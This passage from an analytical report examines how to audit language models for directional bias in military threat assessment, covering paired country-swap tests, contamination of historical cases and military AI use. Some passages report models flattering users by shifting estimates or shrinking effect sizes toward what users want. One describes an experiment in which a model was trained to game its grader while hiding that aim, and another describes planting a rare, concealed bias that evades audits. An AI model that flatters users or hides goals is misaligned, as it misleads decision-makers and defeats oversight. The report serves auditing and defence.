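The United States received some of the most forceful advice in 2025 and the fewest nuclear recommendations in 2026. These results need not conflict, since a country with strong conventional forces has less reason to threaten nuclear war. But they make it hard to say that models are generally more warlike on behalf of one country than another.

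### Advice is different from assessment

Neither benchmark measured the models' estimates of how large the threat was. A recommendation depends on the estimated danger and on how the model weighs the downsides of acting. Two models might both give an attack a 20% chance, yet one might recommend striking first while the other recommends waiting because it gives more weight to casualties. An agency that wanted only the estimate could use either model. A model that always recommends restraint could still overstate the odds of attack threefold.

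Both benchmarks also changed the name of the country receiving the advice, whereas a test of threat assessment should change the name of the adversary. A model may recommend force more often to the United States than to China because it rates America's enemies as more dangerous, because it rates American forces as more likely to win, or because its training data contained more about American governments using force. Only the first would be a bias in threat assessment.

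An auditor can separate advice from assessment by asking the model two questions about the same file in separate conversations: what is the probability that the adversary will attack within 30 days, and what should the government do? If changing the adversary's name changes the recommendation but not the probability, the model may be biased in its advice, but not in its estimate of the threat.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* asked models, among other questions, whether NATO would formally enter the war with Iran after two missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that NATO decides by consensus and that some members would probably object, while Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a markedly higher probability. This comparison shows that models can give different estimates of the danger itself. A paired test would also ask each model about the same missiles fired by a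 different country.

### Changing the region or the language

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, kept the countries anonymous and changed the location of the war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each simulated an air war between six countries, with ten runs per region in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Llama chose an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. The region made no detectable difference to these numbers.

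Region did affect strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and railway stations. Gemini chose them 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea (95% interval 1.25 to 2.65). The study ran only ten wars per model in each region, so it could detect only large differences and could easily have missed a moderate effect on civilian strikes. It also measured target choices, which may have little to do with the models' assessments of how dangerous the enemy was.

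Language may matter more, but not in a consistent direction. In Mehmetcik (2026), *The Shibboleth Effect*, six models played ten games in English and ten in Turkish, acting out a dispute at sea between invented countries. GPT-4o then scored how coercive each statement was, from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores of four of the models.

| Model | English | Turkish | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
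| Llama 4 | 0.645 | 0.765 | +0.120 |
| GPT-4o | 0.505 | 0.520 | +0.015, no clear effect |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.870 | 0.755 | −0.115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.480 | 0.185 | −0.295 |

An agency therefore can't assume that switching languages shifts every model in the same direction, whether toward aggression or restraint. The size of the effects is less certain, because each model always played the same role. Llama played a country based on Greece and Gemini one based on the United States, so it's unclear whether Llama becomes more coercive in Turkish generally or only in that role. The models also replied to one another, so a change in one could have caused a change in the next.

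The translation may also have weakened the disguise. The Turkish briefing called one country's maritime doctrine "Mavi Kıta", which closely resembles "Mavi Vatan", the name of Turkey's real doctrine. A cleaner test would present the same file in both languages to one model at a time and ask for the probability of an attack.

### Home countries and source labels

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review, tested whether models favour the country where their developer is based. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral rated world leaders and countries from 1 to 5. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, rated President Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher in Chinese than in English. But it rated French President Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and Taiwan and Japan above every other country. The model from Mistral,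 a French company, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

DeepSeek thus appears to favour China when compared with other models, but not when its own ratings of different countries are compared. Similarly, a model might rate China as less threatening than other models do, but still as the most threatening country on the list. An auditor of threat assessments should report both comparisons, and should also ask about threat directly, since a model can rate a government poorly and still rate it unlikely to attack anyone.

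Labels on the evidence can have larger effects than the developer's nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The conditions included no stated author, "a person from France" and "a person from China". Average agreement was above 90% when no author was stated.

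Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average agreement fell by about 6 points overall and by about 24 on politics and international relations, compared with 14 on those subjects for Grok 2 and less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people than with unlabelled ones.

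In one example, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the Chinese government's position, which suggests a reason for the difference. An intelligence analyst might instead pay more attention to a source who contradicts their own government.

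This matters for threat assessment because nearly every intelligence report comes with a source. If a model discounts reports from one nationality, it will overstate the threat when those reports are reassuring and understate it when they are alarming. But some discounting is sensible, since a good analyst will give more weight to an allied service that has been right 80% of the time than to one that has been right 50% of the time. A fair paired test should therefore state the same track record in both versions and change only the nationality.

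### When different answers are justified

The same difficulty affects every experiment that uses real countries. North Korea and the United States have different forces, allies and nuclear policies, so advice that differs between them may be correct. Jensen and colleagues write that calling such a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point. When they reviewed a sample of answers from the nuclear experiment, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, a relevant fact that the scenario had left out.

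The same evidence can justify different estimates for different countries. Suppose Country X attacks in 20% of border crises and Country Y in 10%, so the odds of attack are 1 to 4 for X and 1 to 9 for Y. New photographs then show field hospitals, which are four times as likely to appear before an attack as before an exercise. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1 for X and 4 to 9 for Y, or probabilities of 50% and 31%. The correct gap between the two estimates has grown from 10 points to 19. An auditor who treated any gap as bias would therefore find bias in a model that had calculated both probabilities correctly.

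Using invented countries with matching histories removes this excuse, because the model has no outside knowledge that could justify a difference. But it may also remove the bias. If a model has learned to fear a real country, it may judge "Country X" perfectly fairly and go wrong again when an officer uses the real name. Invented countries also lack the decades of history that analysts normally rely on, and an obviously artificial scenario may alert the model that it is being tested. (Disguised historical cases, which the next section covers, are a compromise.)

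Another solution is to keep the real names but write evidence that settles the answer. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did this with short sentences in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. For example, if a country's claims about funding collapsed when its partners checked them, the correct answer was that the country was not credible, whether it was Sweden or Algeria. They swapped the names of countries, politicians and companies in thousands of such sentences and asked 16 models to classify them in English, Russian and Chinese.

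The models favoured Western and wealthier countries, even when asked in Russian or Chinese. Larger models were more biased, while training models to follow instructions reduced the bias. These results are more relevant to threat assessment than the experiments on advice, because the models were judging evidence and the country's name should have made no difference. But the sentences had clear answers, which intelligence files seldom do. Names may well have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when it is easiest to justify using them.

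An auditor can make the test more realistic by using a longer file and adding the relevant history to both versions. If both say that the country attacked in two of its last ten border crises and describe its forces and aims in the same way, changing the country's name should have little effect on the model's estimate. A large remaining gap between the estimates would not prove bias, because the model could know something relevant that the file omits. The auditor could then investigate whether such a fact exists, and anyone who defends the gap should be able to name it.

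### Agreement with the person asking

Some analysts at US Central Command stopped submitting assessments they expected their leaders to dislike. A language model may show a similar bias by shifting its answer towards what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. To test for this, an auditor can send the model the same file three times, telling it once that the requesting officer thinks the enemy is bluffing, once that the officer expects an attack, and once nothing about the officer's opinion.

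*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this design on recent models. The study asked for the probability of seven developments, such as a crewed landing on Mars by 2040, in prompts that included no opinion, a believer's opinion or a sceptic's opinion. It collected 100 answers to each version and measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. For example, a model that goes from 40% to 28% when given a sceptic's opinion has moved 12 of the 40 possible points, or 30%.

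Three of the models, two from Anthropic and one from Google, moved 1 to 7% of the available room towards believers but 22 to 34% towards sceptics. DeepSeek's model moved about half the available room in both directions. Phan and colleagues chose these questions because earlier tests had shown that opinions could change the answers, so the results show that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is.

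If the same imbalance applied to threat assessments, it could produce a directional bias even in an agency whose officers were evenly divided. Suppose a model's neutral estimate of an attack is 40%. An officer who expects the attack moves the estimate 5% of the way to 100%, which gives 43%, and one who doubts it moves the estimate 30% of the way to 0%, which gives 28%. If each kind of officer makes half the requests, the average is 35.5%, 4.5 points below the neutral estimate. Nobody has shown that this happens with military questions, but an agency could check in a day.

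Phan and colleagues also showed why testing one opinion is not enough. When they told models that the user was about to invest in an AI company, the models lowered their estimates of the chance that the AI boom would collapse. The estimates had also fallen in an earlier test, in which the user planned to bet against such companies. At least part of the shift must therefore have had a cause other than a tendency to please the user, such as a tendency to play down whatever the user was counting on.

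A user's wish for a particular result can affect a model's answer even when the user states no belief. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created data on hospital prices in which mergers had raised the average price by about 4% by the end of the period. They asked 14 models to determine the effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that they did not. Across 2,160 answers, some of them to a version about shops, the models that were most accurate on the neutral request were often the most likely to change their estimates when asked to show a particular result. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to find none.

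This request resembles a commander's request for evidence that a campaign is working. Although the user asked for a one-sided case, Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant may choose a sympathetic presentation but should not change the size of the effect. Their argument is convincing because the next reader will see the number without the request that produced it. Because the true effect was known, the experiment also shows that the models moved away from the truth, which a test with unknown answers cannot show.

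A model can be right to shift towards the user's view, because an officer who has spent ten years studying an army may know things that the file leaves out. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore reserves the term "sycophancy" for cases in which the user signals a view, the model moves towards it and the quality of its reasoning suffers.

Two further comparisons help to show whether a model is learning from a user's opinion or flattering the user. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's answers when the same opinion is attributed to the user and to someone else. If the user's opinion has more effect, the model is probably responding to who is asking as well as to the information in the opinion. An auditor can also vary the user's expertise, because an expert's opinion should carry more weight than a beginner's. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' false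 beliefs 64% of the time on average. The users' claimed expertise changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage points, so the models were evidently not treating the opinions as evidence.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a model's advice as the truth plus random error plus a bias towards the user's side. Readers who know the average bias can subtract it, but those who underestimate it remain partly misled. A minister who sees only the finished assessment can't correct for the bias without knowing what the officer told the model.

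### Planting a known bias

If a paired test finds no bias, the model may be unbiased or the test may be too weak to detect any. A positive control can help tell which. Before the audit, a colleague trains some copies of the model to overstate the threat from one country by a known amount and leaves other copies unchanged. The auditors then test all the copies without knowing which were altered.

Suppose auditors test ten copies of a model with a bias of 5 points, ten with a bias of 2 points and ten unchanged copies. They flag nine of the 5-point copies, three of the 2-point copies and one of the unchanged ones. If they then test the agency's real model and find nothing, it probably doesn't have a 5-point bias of that kind, but it could easily have a 2-point one. The one false alarm indicates how often the test would flag an unbiased model.

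The colleague has to measure the planted bias, since training that aims for 5 points may produce 3 or 8. This can be done even with questions that nobody can answer, such as how ready the adversary will be in 2035. The colleague asks both the original and the altered copy, then subtracts the original's estimates from the altered copy's. The difference is the size of the added bias, though nobody knows how biased the original was.

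The precedent is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the system grading its answers would reward, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

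Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a hidden aim is different from a numerical bias. But the result is a warning to agencies that can only send questions to a supplier's model, especially if somebody might have planted a bias in it. A foreign intelligence service or a dishonest contractor could train a model to play down one country's preparations for war, and would try to hide the change.

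One way to hide a directional bias is to make it rare. Suppose the model lowers its estimate by 30 points, but only for files about one strait, which make up 2% of its work. The average bias is then 0.6 points, too small for most paired tests to detect. If the auditor picks 28 files at random, there is a 57% chance that none of them concerns the strait. The auditor should therefore test the most dangerous subjects separately and examine any single scenario with an unusually large gap, even when the average looks normal.

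Positive controls for this kind of sabotage should also be rare and concealed, because auditors who can find a 5-point bias across every scenario may still miss a 30-point bias in a few. An agency could have one team hide such biases and another look for them, first with ordinary access and then with access to the training data and the model's internal workings. If the second team succeeds only with the fuller access, the agency should require that access before buying the model.

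## Using past intelligence failures to test AI models

An auditor could test a language model on past intelligence failures by giving it the reports that analysts had in October 1973 or October 2002, asking for a judgment and comparing it with what happened. This would take only an afternoon, but the model's training text includes how these cases ended. Researchers call the presence of test answers in training text contamination. Because of it, a good score may show only that the model recalled the outcome.

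Contamination can also make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose a test contains ten crises, three of which ended in an attack, and an unbiased model gives each a 30% chance. Its average error is zero. But wars get much more coverage than crises that ended without an attack, so suppose the model recognises the three attacks and answers 100% for those. It still answers 30% for the other seven, so it appears to overstate the threat by 21 points on average. If it recognised all ten, the results would hide any real bias.

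### Telling a model to forget

The easiest fix is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using 477 questions from Metaculus and nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's training cutoff (the date its training text ends), and about 275 resolved after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use nothing later than 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

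The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics, the lowest share for any topic. Li and colleagues suspect that it is harder to make models disregard heavily covered events. If so, the Yom Kippur War would be a difficult test case because so much has been written about it.

Memory explains the models' worse scores on the later questions much better than difficulty does. Human forecasters on Metaculus did about equally well on the earlier and later questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text did not, scored 0.204. The two models scored about the same on questions that were new to both.

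Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. Some leaks are plain, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, answered 100%, and listed the parliaments that had already ratified. A less convincing example is a 4% forecast of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Li and colleagues suspect a leak there too, but a well-informed person in early 2023 might have given the same number.

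### Leaks in the question and the file

A test question can reveal its own answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2025 testing a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could already know the answer only if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. Tests built from historical intelligence files have a similar weakness, because a model that can detect that it is being tested on famous failures can guess that the obvious reading of the file was wrong.

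Searching for old material can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine ranked old pages using later information. Website owners also update pages without changing the date. An auditor should therefore give the model a fixed file and turn off its search tool. The file also needs cleaning, because archives add material to old documents. To build the historical model for *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' credits from scanned books. A declassified estimate may carry a release date or a historian's footnote that reveals even more about what happened later.

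Official training cutoffs are approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. It could have guessed, since newspapers were discussing the meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the official cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

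### Disguising the case

There are four main ways to keep the answer from a model, and they suit different purposes.

| Remedy | Tests the agency's own model? | When is the answer available? | Covers judgments years ahead? | Remaining risk of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised famous cases | Yes | Now | Yes | High unless the disguise is thorough |
| Obscure declassified cases | Yes | Now, if anyone established it | Yes | Probably lower, but hard to check |
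| Models trained only on old text | No | Now | Yes | Low if the text is clean |
| Events after the training cutoff | Yes | Weeks or months later | Rarely | Very low |

Disguising the cases is the most tempting approach because the famous ones are well documented. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), an early language-model simulation of the world wars, renamed the countries and slightly altered the historical facts so that the models would not just replay history.

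Changing the names of countries is not enough to prevent a model from recognizing them. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international disputes, the model GLM-4.7 identified both countries in 45% of active conflicts when the researchers hid only the countries' names, and in 10% when they also hid capitals, leaders, nationalities and telltale places. Business news is harder to disguise. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gave models news about unnamed companies and asked them to pick the right company from four candidates. Commercial models chose correctly 62 to 74% of the time, against 28% for a guess that ignored the text.

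A model can recognise a case without using its outcome to make predictions, though. Restoring the companies' names did not improve the predictions of d1-ultra, one of the models tested. *SocietyBench* (2026) disguised the names and dates in several recent events, including a confrontation between the United States and Iran, and had three other models try to identify the events. Restoring the real names and dates raised the models' calibration score by only one point on average. By contrast, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier research in which models reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, even when the material was disguised and they were told not to use later information. The risk that models will use the outcome is probably high for the Yom Kippur War, because so much of what people have written about the war explains how it turned out.

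Thoroughly disguising a case can remove information needed to interpret it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that names and numbers can help a reader interpret a text as well as identify it. For example, the significance of an order for a hundred landing craft depends on whether the buyer is an island state with a large navy or a country that has never owned any. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulated nuclear crises, defends the use of recognisable history, arguing that entirely new countries would test a less policy-relevant question. That is a fair defence of an experiment on how models behave in a crisis, but an audit of estimates has a stricter requirement, because a model that knows the outcome can get the right answer without using the file.

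### Obscure cases and models trained on old text

A model has probably read much less about a forgotten estimate of a country's coastal artillery than about the missile gap. Governments have declassified many such obscure estimates, and an auditor could use them with less disguise. Li and colleagues' results support this, since models set aside little-noticed business results more easily than elections. But if few people cared about an estimate, there may be no reliable record of whether it was right.

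It is also hard to establish that a model hasn't read a document. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) checked the usual statistical tests for this on statements and minutes from the US central bank. The tests mostly sorted documents by era and type rather than by whether the model had seen them. A more direct check is to ask the model the question without the file. If it answers correctly when given only the date, the auditor should drop the case.

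For that check, the auditor should compare the model with one that cannot have learned the outcome, rather than with guessing. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether economic growth had been strong. They measured how often a model rated a strong period above a weak one, so guessing would score 0.5. Models trained only on earlier text could not have learned the answers, but they still scored as high as 0.64 because they had picked up general expectations about dates and eras. Similarly, a model may do well on a border crisis merely because it has learned that most border crises pass.

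Some models have been trained only on text from before a chosen date, but they are weak. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest they know of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931. It does worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on modern text, even after they allow for questions that would make no sense in 1930. It also knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its training data must include some later text. Luo and colleagues' model, whose training text stops at 1913, answered 27.9% of a set of hard school science questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

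Few of these models stop at a useful date. Luo and colleagues mention a family with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, which covers the missile gap, but those models are tiny and were not built to write assessments. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish text, lists another family, ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. An auditor could give the 2001 version a file on Iraq, because its training data ends before anyone learned that the weapons were missing. But any bias it showed would not show whether the model an agency uses has the same bias. These models are therefore more useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of memory than as substitutes for the model under audit.

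Another approach is to stop a model from learning the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces names with placeholders throughout the training text. This limits recall but doesn't eliminate it, because the software that finds the names misses 10 to 13% of them, and a description can still identify a person or country.

### The war with Iran in 2026

The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to use events that happened after the model was trained. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* did this in March 2026 with the new war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The researchers used news coverage and interviews with five people in the Middle East to pick 11 points between 27 February, just before the first strikes, and 6 March. For each point they wrote three to five questions that could be checked against later events, 42 in all, such as whether Iran would retaliate and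 whether gas prices would rise.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 each answered every question once. All five received the same news articles from 12 outlets. The researchers left the articles unedited to preserve the usual repetition and contradiction. The pool grew from 158 articles at the first time point to 1,787 at the last, and the oldest were dropped when the text became too long. Two researchers read every answer and recorded the probability it gave.

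The study's score is one minus the average size of the error, so answering 50% to every question would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects (0.79) and worst on whether the war would spread and on political leadership (0.67 each). This fits the usual pattern in which intent is harder to judge than material facts. Differences between models are less informative, because the score rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected error of 42 points, while a forecast of 100% has one of only 30. GPT-5.4 scored lowest (0.63), which may partly reflect caution.

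The models also answered five open questions at every point, including how the war would end. Before the first strikes, all of them predicted that pressure and negotiation would settle the crisis fairly quickly. Once the fighting began, they predicted it would last a few weeks. By 6 March they described a war of attrition that would end in an untidy, unofficial ceasefire. Claude's main estimate of the war's length rose from 2–8 weeks to 6–12 weeks and Gemini's from 2–4 to 4–8, but GPT-5.4's barely moved. None predicted a world war at any point.

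Those revisions suggest that the models at first underestimated how long the war would last, but all of the revisions concern that one war. The researchers also compiled these timelines by summarising long answers, which leaves room for interpretation.

The published scores for the 42 questions can't show directional bias either, because they are unsigned. The study doesn't list the outcomes, but its scores and discussion make several of them reasonably clear. In the table below, the questions are reworded so that a higher number means more danger.

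| Question | Average forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the United States strike Iran? | 81% | Yes | −19 |
| Will it put force ahead of sanctions and diplomacy? | 48% | Yes | −52 |
| Will Iran retaliate? | 88% | Yes | −12 |
| Will Iran's strikes be more than symbolic? | 76% | Yes | −24 |
| Will Britain become directly involved? | 35% | No | +35 |
| Will Iran abandon its non-proliferation commitments? | 82% | No | +82 |
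| Will anyone use nuclear weapons? | 9% | No | +9 |

These seven errors average about +3 points, but about −10 without the question on non-proliferation. That question may also have been ambiguous, since Claude wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely but apparently gave a probability of 66%. Someone could make the models look either alarmist or complacent by choosing which questions to include.

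The models show slight evidence of a lean towards "yes". On 27 February each model gave one probability that the United States would strike and another that it would prefer sanctions or diplomacy. The two added up to between 126% and 140%. A government can do some of both, so the totals need not be exactly 100%, but these look too high.

The researchers kept the models' answers, so someone could calculate the signed errors for all 42 questions, but the results wouldn't settle much. If errors about the same war have a correlation of 0.3, 42 questions carry about as much information as three unrelated ones. Scoring an event as "no" because it hasn't happened after a week or so also makes forecasts of slow-moving dangers look too high.

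Even in this study, later information seems to have leaked to one model. Claude's answer about Iranian retaliation on 28 February mentioned that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader, which the study dates to 3 March, and that Iran had already hit American bases. The model could not have learned this in training. Most likely, a news site had updated an article while keeping its original date. Claude then gave the highest estimate of the five, 95%. An auditor who runs a similar test should save each article on the day it appears.

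### A disguised file on Soviet missiles

No one seems to have published a test of language models on declassified intelligence estimates. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Yom Kippur War* describes the closest work, a set of simulations that tried GPT as an "intelligence evaluator" on Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and an invented crisis. The first two are among the most famous surprise attacks in history, so only the invented crisis had no outcome that GPT could have recalled from its training data. The rest of this section is therefore a proposal.

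One test could use the evidence on Soviet long-range missiles from 1959, when American agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy hundreds. It had deployed four by 1961. A simplified file for the model might state that an adversary has successfully tested a new weapon, that its leader boasts of mass production, and that its factories could build several hundred in a few years. The file might add that aerial photographs cover 30% of the possible launch sites and show only the test range. The model has to give the probability that the adversary will have more than 100 launchers in two years.

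To disguise the case, the auditor moves it to another decade and continent, replaces the missile with another weapon that needs large fixed sites, multiplies the quantities by a common factor, and removes any mention of Sputnik. The auditor then asks several models to pick the original from four candidate cases, and rewrites the file until they do little better than a model that hasn't seen the file.

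The auditor also prepares a second version, identical except that its photographs show four launch sites under construction. If the rest of the country is similar, there are about 13 sites in total, so a large deployment is now much more likely. Four models might answer as follows.

| Model | No sites found | Four sites found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 6% | Remembers that the missiles never came |
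| B | 20% | 90% | Uses the evidence |
| C | 85% | 88% | Expects a large force whatever the file contains |
| D | 55% | 97% | Uses the evidence but may start too high |

If the auditor used only the first version, model A would look best. In the second version, model A still gives the historical answer, even though the evidence points the other way. Model C may have memorized the American estimates of the time, or it may assess adversaries like this one the same way regardless of the evidence. Nemkova found something similar with a real country, Israel. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation there in all 30 periods tested, but escalation occurred in only one.

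A model might also follow the evidence when it is strong but rely on memory when it is ambiguous. The auditor can check for this with further versions in which the photographs show one site, or a site that could be a mine.

### Why the historical outcome is not the right answer

Models B and D both respond to the evidence, but they assess the original file differently. The small number of missiles that appeared doesn't prove that B's assessment was right.

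Suppose an analyst initially thinks an adversary is equally likely to be building ten launch sites or none. If the adversary would scatter the sites at random, the chance that photographs of 30% of the country would miss all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Finding nothing should then reduce the probability of a deployment from 50% to about 3%. But if the adversary would build all the sites in one cluster, the chance of missing them is 70%, and the probability should fall only to 41%.

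So any estimate from 3% to 41% could be reasonable, depending on how the adversary builds. Model B's estimate is inside that range. Model D's estimate of 55% is above it, but someone could defend it by arguing that the analyst should have started with higher odds. An auditor who scored both models against the historical answer of zero would mistake reasonable uncertainty for exaggeration.

One way to find a fair range is to give the disguised file to experts who don't recognise it and ask for a probability and the assumptions behind it. The experts may be biased too, so their answers are only a guide. It is better to average over many unrelated cases, provided that nobody chose them because of how they ended.

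### Choosing a balanced set of cases

A test built from famous intelligence failures can reward a biased model if the failures all err in the same direction. If every case is an overestimate, like the missile gap or Iraq in 2002, a model that always predicts a smaller threat than the analysts did will get every one right. A model that always expects the worst will do just as well on a test made up of surprise attacks.

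The test set needs correct estimates as well as both kinds of failure, and the correct ones should outnumber the failures. Otherwise, a model can succeed by contradicting the official estimate every time. Suppose the set contains 4 overestimates, 4 underestimates and 12 correct estimates, 6 of which predicted a real threat. A model that always contradicts the official estimate gets 8 of the 20 right. One that always expects the smaller threat gets 10, as does one that always expects the larger, so none of these habits beats a coin toss. The British assessments of Libya's weapons and the American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 are well-known candidates for the correct group.

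The auditor should also choose cases so that each kind of outcome appears among estimates of capability, readiness and intent. If all the overestimates concern hidden weapons and all the underestimates concern surprise attacks, a model can score well by discounting every report of a weapons programme and accepting every invasion warning.

Detecting a moderate directional bias takes hundreds of forecasts, far more than the famous cases can supply, so most of the test set would have to come from obscure estimates. The auditor could draw these at random from a dated series of documents, look up the outcomes only afterwards, and drop any that nobody can settle. The famous cases are still useful in altered pairs like the missile files, where the auditor knows which way the assessment should change regardless of what actually happened.

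### Could models learn to overcorrect?

A language model's training data includes accounts of the underestimate of Iraq's weapons before 1991 and the overcorrection of 2002, along with the inquiries, memoirs and opinion pieces that drew lessons from them. Training on these texts might bias the model's estimates away from whichever error people wrote about most, but nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis.

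Writing about past intelligence failures could bias a model in either direction. Writing about Iraq could teach it to distrust claims of secret weapons, while writing about Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War could teach it to treat every massing of troops as the start of an attack. The effect might therefore depend on which old case a new file resembles. Because this makes it easy to explain any result afterwards, an auditor should write down the expected direction for each type of case before running a test.

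The simplest test would be to give the model two versions of a file on a suspected weapons programme. One mentions aluminium tubes and a talkative defector, as in Iraq. The other mentions specialised valves and a talkative engineer, with the same track record for the source and the same technical doubts about the equipment. If the model assigns a much lower probability to a weapons programme in the first version, it is probably reacting to the resemblance to Iraq. Some of that reaction could be sensible, because Iraq showed that such tubes can have an innocent use. Stating in both versions that the equipment can have an innocent use would remove that reason for a difference.

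An auditor could also test the yearly ChronoGPT models by giving the 2001 and 2006 versions the same disguised file and checking whether the later model's assessment is more sceptical. The 2001 version's training data contained nothing about the failure to find weapons in Iraq, while the 2006 version's presumably contained a great deal. A difference would be suggestive at best, because the models may be too weak to follow a long file and the world changed in other ways during those years.

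An experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would take several copies of one open model and train some further on accounts of exaggerated threats, some on accounts of missed attacks, and some on unrelated history of the same length. They would then test all the copies on disguised files about other countries and periods. If the copies trained on exaggerated threats gave lower estimates than those trained on unrelated history, and the copies trained on missed attacks gave higher ones, training on past failures would have shifted the models' judgment. An agency should want to know this before it tries to improve a model by training it on the agency's own post-mortems.

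## AI in current military intelligence and the records an audit needs

Experiments and disguised historical files show how a model behaves in a test. To find out whether it shows directional bias in practice, an auditor needs the assessments it helps to write. American forces and intelligence agencies now use language models widely but have published little about how, and they may not be keeping the records an audit would require.

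### What is publicly known

US Central Command used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officers accessed it through the Maven Smart System, a military platform from Palantir. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, describes how it grew from software that classified objects in drone footage into a shared digital map of the battlefield.

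Every target on a list rests on a judgment about what is there, such as whether a warehouse holds missiles, even though the list itself is not a threat assessment. A model that tends to classify ambiguous buildings as military would put too many of them on the list.

Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered its staff commercial chatbots for everyday work through a service called GenAI.mil. The department's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give leading models to all three million military and civilian personnel, at every classification level, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. DefenseScoop reports that by July the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

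The CIA plans to give its analysts AI assistants. By 2024, thousands of American intelligence analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA chatbot, to summarise publicly available material.

Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power also used generative AI, and predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty. But companies have a strong incentive to publicise their successes. Suppose the system gave an 80% chance to each of 20 attacks, including the invasion. The company could advertise the Ukraine forecast whether 16 of them happened, which would make the system well calibrated, or only 5, which would mean it had heavily overestimated the threat.

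### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN disclosed an intelligence error that overstated a threat. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran.

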